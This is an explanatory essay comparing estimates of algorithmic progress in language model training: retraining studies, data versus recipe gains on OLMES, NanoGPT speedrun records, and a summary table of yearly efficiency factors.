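Ho and colleagues' equation assumes the same rate of progress for models of every size. If the retraining results are right, this assumption is wrong for the move from LSTMs to transformers, the most important change in the period. A small academic transformer trained with 10¹⁷ FLOP would gain a factor of 37 over an LSTM, while an industrial one trained with 10²² FLOP would gain a factor of 3,200. The fitted rate is some average across model sizes, so it depends on how many models of each size the dataset contains.

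The mix also changes over time. Suppose methods stopped improving in 2018 and the compute used by the typical model in the dataset then grew tenfold every two years. A fit with the LSTM's exponent would show efficiency growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, only because the models got larger, while a fit with the transformer's exponent would correctly show no growth. A fit to a mixture of both designs would presumably fall somewhere in between.

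A better equation would let the exponents differ between architectures, or let the rate of progress depend on compute. Ho and colleagues tried exponents that change over time but didn't adopt them, though their data may be too noisy to show whether the exponents changed. A simpler check is to estimate the rate separately for small and large models. If the rate is higher for large models, the headline figure overstates how much a university group training small models gained from ten years of research, and understates how much a large company training large models gained.

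### Separating better data from better methods

The retraining runs above all used the same training text, so they leave out progress in data, which could be large. Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's explainer that if efficiency improved 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Their architectures don't seem different enough to explain that gap, and Ho suspects that better data accounts for much of it.

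In a September 2026 experiment, researchers took one published model recipe and one public training corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the corpora from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered web corpus. The researchers trained models on combinations of recipe and corpus with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, using GPT-2's tokenizer throughout. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions.

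At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These reductions correspond to factors of 1.51 a year for data and 1.24 a year for recipes. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the progress came from data.

The two gains should multiply to a factor of 44, but moving from the oldest recipe and corpus to the newest pair gave a total compute gain of only about 15 times, or 1.57 times a year. So the gains overlap heavily when expressed as compute. The researchers describe them as mostly independent because adding a fixed effect for each recipe and each corpus explains 88% of the variation in OLMES scores. Both can be true because the compute needed to gain one point changes along the curve, so score gains can add up even when compute savings don't multiply.

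### How OLMES may favour data

The researchers couldn't compare each model's loss on its own corpus, because each model would then be tested on different text. They could have measured bits per byte on a separate text, which might have given a different split. Developers of recent corpora select text partly by whether it improves benchmark results, so some of the factor of 12 may come from training text that resembles OLMES questions.

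A corpus can count as progress on one test and as a step backwards on another. On WikiText, the Pile looked 60 times as efficient as a filtered web corpus by the 1/20 rule. In the OLMES experiment, it did much worse than OpenWebText, even though the Pile is newer and more varied. The researchers' explanation is that patents, court opinions, biomedical papers and code don't help much with general multiple-choice questions.

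Improvements in recipes may look larger when models are compared on loss. The 2021 recipe, GPT-NeoX, scored below GPT-2's recipe on OLMES at the largest budget but had a lower loss on held-out educational web pages. OLMES scores are also noisier than loss, which makes small gains from recipes harder to detect. On perplexity, data's share of the gains would probably be smaller than two-thirds, but no one has run that comparison.

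Scale could move the split in either direction. Small models have little capacity, so poor text may harm them more than it harms large ones. But OpenWebText contains only about 9 billion tokens, and a much larger run would have to repeat it many times, which would increase the advantage of newer corpora. Some recipe changes, such as those that keep long training runs stable, also help little at 10¹⁹ FLOP but a lot at the frontier.

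### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a web corpus, in the shortest time on eight H100 GPUs. The starting point was a May 2024 run that reproduced the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in 45 minutes. In an April 2026 note, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors, which had cut the time to 1.43 minutes by March.

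That is a 31-fold speed-up in under two years, but the field's methods didn't improve that fast. Many early records came from applying techniques that researchers had already published elsewhere. By METR's classification, imported ideas gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, adapted ideas 3.0-fold and newly invented ideas only 1.6-fold. So it makes more sense to spread the gain over the years since GPT-2's release in 2019.

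In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach uses the speedrun to estimate that training efficiency, measured in FLOP rather than time, improved by a factor of 1.61 a year from 2019 to 2026. This excludes gains from better data, because the training text stays the same. A rough allowance for those gains raises the rate to about 2.2. Gundlach, who also led the retraining study, points out that the study's estimate for models near 10¹⁸ FLOP is 1.58 a year, almost the same as 1.61. But the 1.58 figure covers 2012 to 2023 and includes the switch to transformers. From 2019 to 2023, which both estimates cover, the retraining study's estimates give a total gain of 2.85 times, compared with 6.8 times at the speedrun rate.

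Part of that gap may exist because contestants over-optimise for a single target. They can use tricks that work only for this model size and this loss, and the competition's founder has said that some of these tricks probably won't scale. However, the gains look only slightly smaller on the larger models tested than on small ones. Gundlach also thinks the retraining study probably missed some innovations.

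A different kind of system can also reach a fixed target faster. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, October 2026) reported reaching the target in 6.7 seconds, down from 39.9. The method builds a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text, uses it to find which words usually follow the last few, and gives these to the network as hints. The hints lowered the loss on some famous passages, including one from *Moby-Dick*, from 3.4–4.6 to 0.03–0.19, but most of the benefit comes from more ordinary phrases.

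Ho and colleagues would exclude such a model because it retrieves stored text. Earlier records had already brought the total speed-up to about 68 times. Counting this one would raise the total to about 400 times, and the yearly speed-up in training time since 2019 from a factor of 1.8 to 2.4. According to Brunborg, the entry cut the record time by 83%, slightly more than the combined 81% cut from all earlier records since January 2025. Anyone using this series should decide in advance whether retrieval counts.

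The speedrun's list of records also includes only successes. djdumpling (2026), a contestant, describes dozens of failed experiments behind a record that saved 0.6 seconds. Leaving out failures doesn't make the winning times wrong, but it hides how much work and compute each gain took. Prime Intellect, which ran AI agents on the task, published about 10,000 run logs, so outsiders can examine those agents' failures too.

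Picking the best result can exaggerate gains that are close in size to the noise. METR (2026) let AI agents try to improve on a March 2026 record and later re-tested their best versions. The best score so far had overstated progress, and the apparent gains by two models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared completely. Official records are less prone to this if the organisers average enough runs, but many recent records improved the time by less than 1%.

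The speedrun includes methods that a dataset of papers would miss. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that many of the improvements behind that drop had appeared only in the competition's code repository.

### The yearly rates side by side

The table below compares the main estimates. The first three use published models and the others use retraining. Andrej Karpathy's figure, which Willison (2026) quotes, measures the cost of training a model that matches the largest GPT-2 on CORE, a combination of 22 benchmarks. It therefore includes the effect of cheaper hardware.

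| Estimate | Test | Models | Period | Training compute (FLOP) | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, published version | Perplexity on Penn Treebank and WikiText | About 231 published models | 2012–2023 | Mostly 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10²² | 3.0 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined capability score | Most capable models at each date | 2023–2025 | Frontier runs | 6 |
| Scher | Index of ten benchmarks | Cheapest models to reach each score | 2023–2025 | Varies by score | 16 (median) |
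| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Loss on C4 | Retrained LSTMs and transformers | 2012–2023 | About 10²², extrapolated | 2.1 |
| Recipes crossed with corpora | OLMES | GPT-2 to OLMo-2 recipes | 2019–2025 | 10¹⁹ | 1.57 (recipes alone 1.24) |
| Gundlach | Loss on FineWeb | NanoGPT speedrun records | 2019–2026 | About 10¹⁸ | 1.61 |
| Karpathy, quoted by Willison | CORE | GPT-2 and a modern equivalent | 2019–2026 | Not given | 2.5 (cost) |

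The 1.57 and 1.61 figures agree mostly by coincidence, because only the first includes the effect of better data. The comparable figure for recipes alone is 1.24, close to the 1.3 a year that the retraining study predicts for 2019 to 2023. The speedrun is the outlier, perhaps because its contestants searched for every possible saving, while the other two studies tested a fixed list of well-known methods.

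The retraining study gets 2.1 times a year, while Ho and colleagues get 3.0. Untested methods, better tuning, the switch to word pieces and biases in the published record are more plausible explanations for the gap than better data. At the OLMES rate of 1.51 times a year, better data would more than close the gap, but most of the models in Ho and colleagues' dataset appear to have trained on the benchmarks' own training sets. Those sets didn't change, so improvements in web corpora can't have helped those models. The uncertainty in both estimates is also large enough that there may be no real gap.

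The rates of 6 and 16 are harder to check by retraining because they cover models that get much of their ability from post-training, which none of the retraining experiments include.
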